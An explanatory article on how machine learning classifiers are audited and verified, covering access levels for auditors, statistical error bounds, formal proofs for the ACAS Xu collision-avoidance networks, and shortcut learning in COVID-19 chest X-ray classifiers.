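# Verifying and inspecting machine learning classifiers

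## What it means to verify or inspect a classifier

A classifier is a trained computer program that assigns an input to one of several classes. "Trained" means that a learning procedure derived the sorting rule from past examples, instead of a person writing it by hand. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, banks use them to pick out payments that look fraudulent, and hospitals use them to mark the X-rays a doctor should read first. The people with the strongest reasons to check a classifier, such as a regulator or a customer whose card stopped working, usually do not own it and often are not allowed to look inside it.

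Take a bank that screens card payments with a very small classifier. It has two inputs: the amount of the payment, in hundreds of dollars, and the number of other payments on the same card in the past hour. Training has fixed a weight for each input, 0.5 for the amount and 1 for the earlier payments. The classifier multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

score = 0.5 × amount in hundreds + 1 × earlier payments

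If the score is above a threshold of 4, the label is "fraud" and the bank blocks the payment. A $300 payment after two others scores 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 and goes through, while a $600 payment after two others scores 3 + 2 = 5 and is blocked. The inputs at which the label changes form the decision boundary, which here is a straight line from $800 with no earlier payments to $0 with four. Classifiers in real use have the same parts, but they can have millions of weights and a boundary too crooked to draw.

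The label can be wrong in two ways. If a tourist buys a coffee and then a $700 camera, the score is 4.5 and the bank blocks an honest purchase, which is a false positive. If a thief makes a single $500 purchase, the score is 2.5 and the bank allows it, which is a false negative. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the thief, but it would also block any purchase over $400.

### Verification and inspection

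Verification means establishing, by proof or by a test with a known error rate, that a classifier satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of a property. Inspection means examining a classifier's parameters (its weights and similar learned numbers), code, data or behaviour to learn how it reaches its outputs. Bollig (2025), in *A Brief Account of Explainability, Interpretability, and Verifiability in AI*, similarly distinguishes between asking what a system computes and asking how.

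Some properties of the bank's classifier can be verified by proof from its formula. For example, raising the amount of a payment can never turn "fraud" into "no fraud", because the weight on the amount is positive and a larger amount can only raise the score. Inspecting the two weights, 0.5 and 1, shows how the classifier compares its inputs, for instance that one earlier payment counts as much as $200. But the weights don't show what share of thefts score below the threshold, since that depends on how thieves behave. Someone can understand this classifier completely and still not know whether it meets a specification such as "misses fewer than one theft in a hundred".

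An auditor (the outside party that does the checking) can also measure a classifier's error rate without seeing its weights, by submitting a few thousand payments whose true status is known and counting the mistakes.

People can verify what a classifier does before they understand how it works, even when they can see all its weights. Bollig describes a toy hiring classifier that takes two grades and invites the candidate if the score is 5 or more. In its simplest form, the score is the larger of the two grades. Bollig then replaces this rule with a small neural network, a chain of weighted sums in which negative intermediate results become zero, with ten learned numbers. Grades of 3 and 2 give 3.049, and grades of 4 and 9 give 9.026, so the network approximates the larger grade, but hardly anyone would guess that from a list of numbers beginning 0.33, 0.20, −0.1, 1.13.

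For whole-number grades from 0 to 10, we can verify that the network always gives the same label as the simple rule by trying all 121 pairs. This doesn't require knowing what the weights do. If the specification also covers fractional grades, the property fails. Grades of 4.6 and 0, for example, score about 5.03, so the network's label is an invitation while the simple rule's is a refusal.

### What each level of access can answer

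How far a check can go depends on what the auditor may see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call the ability to submit inputs and see outputs black-box access, and full access to a model's weights and internal workings white-box access, with shades of grey between. They add "outside-the-box" access for material such as source code, training data and documentation. A finer list is more useful for classifiers:

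| What the auditor sees | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Which label does this input get? How often is the label wrong on a sample? | Why, and what happens on inputs nobody tried |
| Explanations | What would have changed this one result? | Whether the explanation matches the real computation |
| Parameters | How does this model turn inputs into a score? | How well the scores match events in the world |
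| Code | How did the provider train the model, and towards what goal? | Which rule came out of the training |
| Training data | Which cases did the model learn from, and who is missing? | Which of many possible models resulted |
| Records of outcomes | Did the labels turn out to be right? | Cases the label cut short, such as a blocked payment |

The provider is the party that owns or runs the classifier. Its explanations are often counterfactual, meaning that they state which change in the input would have changed the output. For example, the tourist would be told that the payment would have gone through if the camera had cost $600.

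Outcomes have their own row because they come from the world, and even full access to the model does not provide them. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a proposal for a wider European system of AI audits, also treats them as a separate level. Its example is an investigation in which the news organisation ProPublica used actual outcomes to examine a score that predicts reoffending.

Outside researchers often have access only to a system's outputs, while a company's own teams may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether outputs are enough. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box access is the minimum for any meaningful audit, because the same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so only the finished model gives evidence about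 the system people will face. Other materials, such as the training goal, can still be useful. They recount that around 2017, one of the goals in Facebook's ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional posts. An auditor who read the training goal could have asked about that number years before a whistleblower made the problem public in 2021.

Casper and colleagues argue that the minimum is not enough, though they don't dispute it. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, the auditor's choice of inputs biases the result, and a provider who knows the test can change the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

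In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and had a simulated auditor estimate how far each one's average prediction differed between two groups of people. More queries cut the estimation error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense, since an auditor can estimate a difference in average predictions from the outputs alone.

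Their second experiment used 1,500 classifiers and a dishonest provider, who sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor had to tell honest answers from swapped ones. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the chance of ranking a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so that 0.50 is guessing. With labels alone the auditor stayed at about 0.50, however many queries it made. Adding the raw score and then the internal layers raised the average to roughly 0.69. These were artificial classifiers with five inputs each, and 0.69 is still a weak detector, so the exact figures will not carry over to a bank. The result does undercut one of the arguments in Cen and Alur, who wrote that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That holds only if the provider passes on the model's real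 answers. (Cen is an author of both papers.)

### What a random test establishes

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 payments at random from the bank's traffic, finds out which were fraudulent, and sees that the classifier labelled all 3,000 correctly. How good is the classifier?

If a classifier's unknown error rate is p, it gets one random case right with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 1,000, the probability of no errors in 3,000 cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%, and a higher p would make that result even less likely. So an auditor who finds no errors in 3,000 cases can say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For other sample sizes, setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit on the error rate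 is about 3/n.

Medical researchers know this as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess drug trials, recommends it but warns that seeing no side effects does not show that a drug has none. A similar calculation works when there are some errors, and a single mistake in 3,000 cases raises the upper limit to about 1 in 630. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argued that researchers should routinely report classification results with this kind of upper limit on the true error rate, calculated from the errors on a set of test cases.

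The limit does not depend on how large or hard to understand the classifier is, but it holds only if the test cases are fresh, meaning that they were not used in training, and independent. For example, 3,000 payments by the same ten customers are not independent. The test cases must also be of the same kind as the cases the auditor wants to draw conclusions about. A test on last spring's payments in Ohio gives no guarantee about next year's payments in Brazil, or about thieves who have changed their methods.

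A low overall error rate can also hide a high rate of missed fraud. If only 30 of the 3,000 payments were fraudulent and the classifier caught all 30, the same arithmetic allows a miss rate of nearly 1 in 10. Attackers also don't choose their payments at random, so a classifier that errs once in 10,000 ordinary cases may err every time on some odd input that an attacker has discovered. Ruling that out requires a proof over all inputs, which is feasible for some small networks.

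### Three senses of consistency

People who ask for a classifier to be applied "consistently" may want any of three things, and a system can provide one without the others.

They may want the bank to apply the same rule to every person. The bank fails to do this if it quietly gives its wealthy clients a threshold of 6, or if an employee lets a friend's payments through unchecked.

They may want the model to stay the same over time. If the bank retrains every week, the classifier an auditor tested in March will have been replaced by April, and the error rate the auditor established may no longer apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, includes system logs and the histories of saved model versions among the records companies could open to auditors. These records would help show which model was running at a given time.

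The last sense is agreement between the rule described and the rule applied. The bank's leaflet might give the threshold as 4 while the computer uses 3.5. The bank would then apply the same rule to every customer every month, but it would not be the rule in the leaflet. The best-known case outside machine learning is Volkswagen's engine software, which was built to defeat emissions tests.

In *Accountable Algorithms*, a law review article by computer scientists and legal scholars, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) call their version of consistency procedural regularity. It requires an authority to make its decisions under an announced set of rules and apply them the same way in each case. They also want the authority to fix and record the rule before it knows whose cases will come up, so that it cannot shape the rule around a particular person. They acknowledge that these requirements don't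 make the rule a good one. For example, a bank could apply a discriminatory formula the same way to every applicant.

### Why publishing the source code does not settle the matter

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing the code behind a secret rule is often neither sufficient nor necessary for accountability.

One reason source code is insufficient is that reading it is a poor way to predict what a program will do. Heartbleed, a serious security flaw in widely used internet software, remained for two years in code anyone could read. Machine learning makes prediction harder because the code contains only the learning method, while the decision rule is in the learned numbers. The bank's code might contain the instruction "find the weights that best separate past fraud from past honest payments" but not the numbers 0.5 or 1.

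Publishing a rule also does not show people whether it was the rule that decided their own case. If a program makes random choices, such as which tax returns to audit, an official could rerun it until it produced the names they preferred, and the code would look the same. Some systems also update themselves after every decision, so any disclosure is out of date as soon as it appears.

The claim that disclosure is unnecessary relies on other tools. Programmers can design software that comes with a proof of its properties. A provider can issue a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes a model without revealing it, and later supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the model is true without revealing anything else. Kroll and colleagues stress that designers have to build these tools in from the start. No general procedure can determine whether any given program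 has a given property, and testing a finished system covers only the inputs tried.

The argument is convenient for companies that would rather disclose nothing. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated. Google's position sounds similar to that of *Accountable Algorithms*, but the paper calls for providers to replace disclosure with a proof that outsiders can check, so it does not support a provider that offers neither code nor proof.

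### Three kinds of secret

Transparency means making information about a classifier available to a specified audience. The choice of audience matters because a regulator bound to confidentiality can safely see information that a newspaper should not print. Providers who resist transparency usually cite one of three kinds of secret.

Protecting trade secrets is the most common reason to withhold a classifier's weights. A competitor who obtained them could copy the product without paying to develop it. Allowing only black-box access protects these secrets less well than it seems to. Anyone who can query the bank's classifier can raise the amount until the label flips, which happens just above $800 with no earlier payments and just above $600 with one. Those two numbers determine the whole decision boundary. Larger models take far more work to analyze this way, but Goyal and colleagues note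 that outsiders have used ordinary queries to work out characteristics of models and even extract training data.

Personal data is a separate matter, because it belongs to the people in the records and the provider may have no right to disclose it. Training data for a credit or medical classifier contains people's financial or medical histories. The output can also be private, such as the fact that a tax office selected someone for audit.

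Some details would help people evade the classifier if they were disclosed. A thief who knows the bank's formula can charge $800 every two hours to a card that nobody else is using and never trigger the block. Providers are right to worry about this, but they can overstate the risk. Disclosure helps an evader only where an input is a rough stand-in for what the provider wants to know and is easy to change. A thief can easily wait two hours, but a loan applicant cannot change their age, so a lender can publish the weight it puts on age without helping applicants cheat.

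## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. It compares the aircraft's course with that of a nearby "intruder" and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3. For an experimental version, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to choose the advisory. Each network is a classifier with five classes. It computes a score for every advisory and chooses the one with the lowest score.

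Anyone can download the 45 networks with all their weights, and developers of verification tools have been testing them since 2017.

### Why a network replaced a lookup table

The original logic is a table of scores. Engineers divided seven quantities into steps: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For every combination, an optimisation program computed a score for each of the five advisories. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, counted 120 million combinations. The scores took up over 2 gigabytes, even after engineers thinned the table by a factor of 180.

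A phone can hold that much data, but aircraft need certified computers, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues judged that anything under 120 megabytes would fit on the older hardware. They trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, which is a problem when there may be 30 intruders and only one second between advisories. So they trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine vertical times and five previous advisories. Only one has to run in any given situation.

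In 10 million simulated encounters, the rate of near mid-air collisions was 1.45 per 10,000 with the final networks and 1.47 with the table. The networks did slightly worse on one measure, reversing the direction of a turn in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

Simulations can still miss a small region where the network's output is wrong, because a network accepts every distance and angle between a table's finite entries. By the rule of three, a fault that never appears in 10 million random encounters could still occur as often as about once in 3 million.

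Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote down ten properties and tried to prove them for every input they cover. In plain words, two of them are:

- If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict".
- If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right".

For a computer, "near" and "from the left" must be written as ranges of feet and degrees. These ranges form a condition on the inputs, which Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues call the precondition in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. They call the required output the postcondition, and the two together make up the specification.

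### How a verifier works

The networks are built like Bollig's toy hiring network, but with more layers of weighted sums. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 learned numbers.

A ReLU is "on" when it passes its number through and "off" when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the network just computes weighted sums of its inputs, like the bank's fraud score, and finding the largest possible value is easy. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, so no verifier can check them all.

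Verifiers get around this by calculating bounds. Take a tiny network with one input, x, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU's output also lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2, which is true but too loose to show whether y can exceed 1.5.

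The verifier then splits the range at x = 0.5 and calculates the bounds again:

- From 0 to 0.5, 2x − 1 is never positive, so the first ReLU outputs zero. The second outputs at most 1, so y ≤ 1.
- From 0.5 to 1, the first ReLU outputs at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so y ≤ 1.5.

Every x lies in one of the two halves, so this proves that y never exceeds 1.5. The true maximum is 1, which y reaches at both ends of the range, because y equals 1 − x on the left half and (2x − 1) + (1 − x) = x on the right half.

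If the specification had been y ≤ 0.9, the verifier could have returned x = 1 as a counterexample, since that input gives y = 1. If the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample before time runs out, it returns "unknown".

The first bound was loose because the calculation allowed both ReLUs to reach their maximums at once, although the first peaks at x = 1 and the second at x = 0. Bounding each ReLU by a linear function of x avoids this. The first ReLU's output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and in between it stays below the line joining those points, so it is never more than x. The second is always 1 − x. Adding them gives y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1, which is the true maximum, without any splitting.

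In a network with 300 ReLUs, bounds calculated from straight lines are also somewhat loose. Most of the best current tools therefore calculate these bounds first, then split the problem into smaller cases wherever the bounds are too loose. These tools need access to the weights, but cryptographic methods can let a provider prove such a guarantee while keeping the network secret.

### The Reluplex experiment of 2017

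Katz and colleagues named their program Reluplex because it adds ReLUs to the simplex method, a standard way of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. They gave it a network's equations together with the opposite of the property they wanted to prove. Any numbers that satisfied both were a counterexample, and if the program established that none existed, the property held.

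Earlier approaches split every ReLU into its on and off cases, which quickly becomes impractical. Reluplex lets a ReLU's output temporarily mismatch its input and repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds were tight enough to fix all the others as on or off.

They first compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours each. Two of the solvers answered none, and the best answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The ten real properties took much longer. These are seven of them:

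| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 time-outs | 110 hours for the proofs |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | 84 proofs | 11 hours |
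| Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Time-out | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the other three properties, for one network each, in 5 to 50 hours. The counterexample in the last row revealed a real error, because the network's advisory for that input differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of this mismatch, and the plan was to retrain the network.

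Katz and colleagues also produced robustness certificates, which are proofs that no input within a given distance of a particular one receives a different label. In one of the five situations they tried, Reluplex proved that no counterexample existed when each input value could change by up to 0.025, but found one when the limit was 0.05. In another, the proof took six seconds for changes up to 0.01 and four hours for changes up to 0.1.

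Certificates like these are useful against small measurement errors or manipulations. But each covers only the neighbourhood of a single input, whereas a property such as "the network never advises 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is directly ahead" covers a whole region of inputs.

### What current verifiers can prove

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers that started in 2020. Its 2025 round included 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, based on the ten original properties. Tools had 116 seconds to answer each one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three of the seven tools answered all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. These answers covered the property on which Reluplex had timed out.

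A tool called nnenum took less than 2 seconds on each of the first dozen of these questions. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, took about 8 seconds on each, including about 6 for start-up. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours for each proof of the first property. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since nnenum ran on a cloud machine with 64 virtual processors and α,β-CROWN on one with a graphics processor. By 2026 the task was a tutorial exercise in MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026).

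Larger networks are harder, though size is a poor guide. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2025:

| Networks | Learned numbers in each | Time limit | Questions settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds each | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds each | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 6 hours in all | 150 of 150 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds each | 125 of 200 |
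| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds each | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 6 hours in all | 18 of 18 |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than it looks, because some of its questions allow only a single pixel to change. The questions about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, allow every pixel to change slightly, and transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The people who set the questions for the transformers and the 100-class classifiers also removed any that a simple method could already prove.

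Dolcetti and colleagues complain that researchers mostly verify simple networks, while large language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Even VGG-16 has about a thousandth as many.

The competition also shows that black-box testing can miss violations that a verifier finds. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs it finds, and reports that a property holds if it sees no violation. On the 1,080 questions about sentence classifiers, it reported at least 795 properties as holding. α,β-CROWN proved 433 and found counterexamples to the other 647, so SobolBox missed at least 362 violations, even though these networks have only 30 inputs.

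### Why exact verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also be fast for a large class of logic puzzles, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof builds the puzzles out of ReLUs. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can combine thousands of these conditions, and they can all be 1 at once exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

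The worst case is not necessarily typical. VNN-COMP 2025 included 100 random puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables, and three tools solved them all. But no one can guarantee in advance that a particular network will be easy to verify.

Complete methods, such as Reluplex, always reach the right answer given enough time and exact arithmetic. Incomplete methods save time by calculating bounds once, perhaps with a little splitting, and then stopping. If an incomplete method proves a property, the property holds, but if the proof fails, the property may still hold. In the small example, the first calculation (y ≤ 2) was incomplete and could not confirm the true statement that y stays below 1.5.

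Randomized smoothing gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only with a stated statistical confidence and applies to a vote rather than to the original classifier. The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and outputs the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label would get at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then no change to the input shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For example, if 1,000 out of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the rule of three puts p above 99.7% with 95% confidence, and the label is safe against any change shorter than about 2.7σ.

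Smoothing needs only black-box access and works on networks far too large for exact methods. But the guarantee applies to the vote, so the provider has to use the vote in deployment, which can mean running the network a thousand times for every decision. The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong. And because it covers one input at a time, it could not establish that an intruder directly ahead never leads to "clear of conflict".

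### Wrong and missing specifications

A correct proof of the wrong property can give false confidence. A counterexample can also turn out to be harmless. In the Reluplex experiment, the second property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is far away and slow, and 35 networks violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if the aircraft is already turning, another turn can score better even when the intruder is distant.

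Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, checked the tables themselves and found that they violate several of the ten properties. For example, the tables satisfy the "strong right" property if the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" or a left turn, but not if it was a right turn. Reluplex had proved this property for only one of the 45 networks. Either the tables or the property must be wrong in those situations, and Boniol and colleagues leave open which should be the standard.

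The list of properties may also leave out something important, since none of the ten requires a network to match the tables in general. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables, state by state. The networks matched the table in 92% to 99% of states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where it calls for a turn. Proving all ten properties would not have revealed this mismatch. Julian and colleagues had found 90% to 94% agreement on turns for their single large network. Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the tables, since the newer ones contain about 90 million states each and the 2018 table had 120 million in all.

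The properties also concern one advisory at a time, but whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a sequence of advisories and on how fast the aircraft can turn. The network is only one part of the system. Julian and colleagues describe a version in which other software processes the network's scores before choosing an advisory. It adjusts them, averages them over several estimates of the intruder's position, and combines the scores for several intruders. A proof about the network's lowest score may therefore not hold for the final advisory. Dolcetti and colleagues criticise their field for verifying models rather than systems.

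Researchers can partly address this by testing a proposed property on the reference table before trying to prove it for a network. They can also use tools such as CORA to analyse a network together with the motion of the vehicle it controls.

Boniol and colleagues propose dropping the network. They converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to exactly the same advisory as the table. The five diagrams together take up about 12 megabytes, well under the 120 that older hardware can hold, and checking a property on them is quick and exact. But the diagrams store only the winning advisory, not the scores, so they can't yet handle encounters with several intruders.

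### Rounding errors

Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network performs thousands of such additions, and different chips may do them in different orders. When two advisories have nearly the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the network selects.

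In 2025, the organisers of VNN-COMP found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of results, one of which allows for a discrepancy of one in a million. Reluplex had a related weakness because it used rounded arithmetic for speed. Katz and colleagues built in regular checks on the accumulated error, but acknowledged that these did not guarantee a correct result.

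One solution is to include the rounding in the bounds, as the tool PyRAT does. Another is to leave a margin, so that someone who needs y ≤ 1.5 proves y ≤ 1.49 and can ignore rounding errors smaller than 0.01. If the inputs form a finite list, one can also test the deployed program on all of them. Boniol and colleagues checked the code generated from their diagrams against every entry in the tables. A network that accepts any distance and angle has too many possible inputs to test them all in practice.

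### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that a property holds, it may not provide any evidence that others can check.

To find out how often tools report false properties as proved, the α,β-CROWN team wrote 50 false properties with counterexamples that ordinary search methods are unlikely to find. In the 2025 competition, NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of these properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. These wrong answers earned points under one of the two scoring rules. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its team had designed the test.

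Questions with known answers help to expose bugs, as does running several independent tools on the same property. A proof certificate provides a stronger check: the verifier writes out its reasoning in small steps, and a separate, much simpler program checks each one. For the small example, a certificate could state that the range splits at x = 0.5, that y ≤ 1 on the left and that y ≤ 1.5 on the right, and show the arithmetic behind each bound. People then have to trust only the checker, which can be short enough to read in full. Researchers have been developing verifiers that produce certificates since at least 2022, but VNN-COMP does not yet require them. Kaulen and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a long-term goal.

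### Certification in aviation

In 2018, Julian and colleagues wrote that using neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics was unprecedented. The tables are still the certified form of ACAS Xu. In 2026, Boniol and colleagues described the tables as the logic used in operation and the networks as a proposed approximation. Dolcetti and colleagues want regulators to require guarantees for machine learning systems, as standards already do for other safety-critical software.

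The aviation industry is preparing for such requirements. In 2023 the European aviation regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for learned components. Collins has also given VNN-COMP three networks that estimate how much working life an aircraft part has left. It expects authorities to require high-assurance verification before approving such products. Some of Collins's properties require the estimate to stay stable when sensor readings change slightly, and others require it to move in the right direction as the readings shift. In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 62 of Collins's questions, but both types of property cover only inputs near particular test cases.

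## Finding out what chest X-ray classifiers rely on

Katz and colleagues could write their ten collision-avoidance properties as ranges of feet and degrees. Nobody can describe pneumonia pixel by pixel in the same way, so a verifier cannot prove that a medical classifier bases its diagnosis on the lungs. Researchers have to inspect the classifier to find out what it relies on. Sometimes they find a shortcut, a cue that goes along with the correct label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

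In 2020 researchers built many classifiers to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often reporting high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that classifiers built this way got most of their performance from shortcuts.

### How the shortcuts got into the data

Many of the published classifiers had been trained on two separate collections. The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from a GitHub repository of 408 images, taken from scientific papers and websites. The X-rays of patients without it came from ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, therefore predicted the label almost as well as the disease did.

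Researchers who published classifiers usually released directions for making a model instead of the trained model, as DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave and Janizek's team therefore followed the directions and trained hundreds of its own models, so its results apply to close copies of the published classifiers.

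The team also built a second dataset that looked safer, with 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images from the same region of Spain. They trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on both. The figures below are AUCs from the 2020 preprint. An AUC is the chance that a random positive image scores higher than a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
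|---|---|---|
| American hospital and GitHub | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first group of classifiers lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The second result surprised the team, who had expected fewer shortcuts in images from one region. The preprint's tables point to a possible shortcut. The X-ray beam entered from the patient's front in 58% of the Spanish COVID-19 images, compared with 5% of the negative ones. A program that recognised only the direction of the beam would have an AUC of about 0.77 on those images. It would be useless on the other dataset, because the front view is more common there in the American images (40%) than in the GitHub ones (26%).

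DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap did not close when they counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

### Saliency maps

The drop shows that something is wrong, but not which cues are responsible. To find them, the team started with saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its importance to the score.

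The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. For the bank's fraud classifier, the gradient is the two weights, 0.5 and 1. In a network, one calculation backwards from the score through the layers gives the values for all pixels at once. This requires white-box access.

A gradient can miss a cue that has already had its full effect on the score. Suppose the score equals the brightness x of a marker until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the score would be 0 without the marker. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a baseline, such as an all-black image, and changing it into the real image in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. In the example,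 the gradient is 1 over the first half of the steps and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the total change of 2 gives 1, the amount the marker added to the score.

The team used a version called Expected Gradients, which averages the result over many baselines, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. Some of the maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the side markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely look at any of these to diagnose COVID-19.

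### Generated images that change the label

A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, but not what about them matters. The team therefore used a method called CycleGAN to train networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and the reverse. Two networks convert the images, while two others learn to tell converted images from real ones. The converters improve until their output is hard to tell from real X-rays. Training also penalizes them when converting an image there and back doesn't return the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. People can then compare an X-ray before and after conversion.

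The converters made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. These changes showed only what a classifier *could* use, because CycleGAN is trained on the images without using the classifier. The team therefore fed the converted images to the classifiers, which reliably gave the opposite label. Each converted image is thus a counterfactual explanation, though an imprecise one because it changes many things at once.

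To separate the cues, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the classifier's probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost one half. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect. The positive image was still classified as positive, though its probability fell from 99.995% to 98.8%. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tend to be in the positive images, raised the probability from about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. These figures come from individual X-rays, so they show how strong a cue can be but not how often it decides the diagnosis.

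Testing at a new hospital would have caught only part of this problem. The patient's position differs between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a classifier that relies on position keeps some of its accuracy at another hospital for the wrong reason. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease.

At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent.

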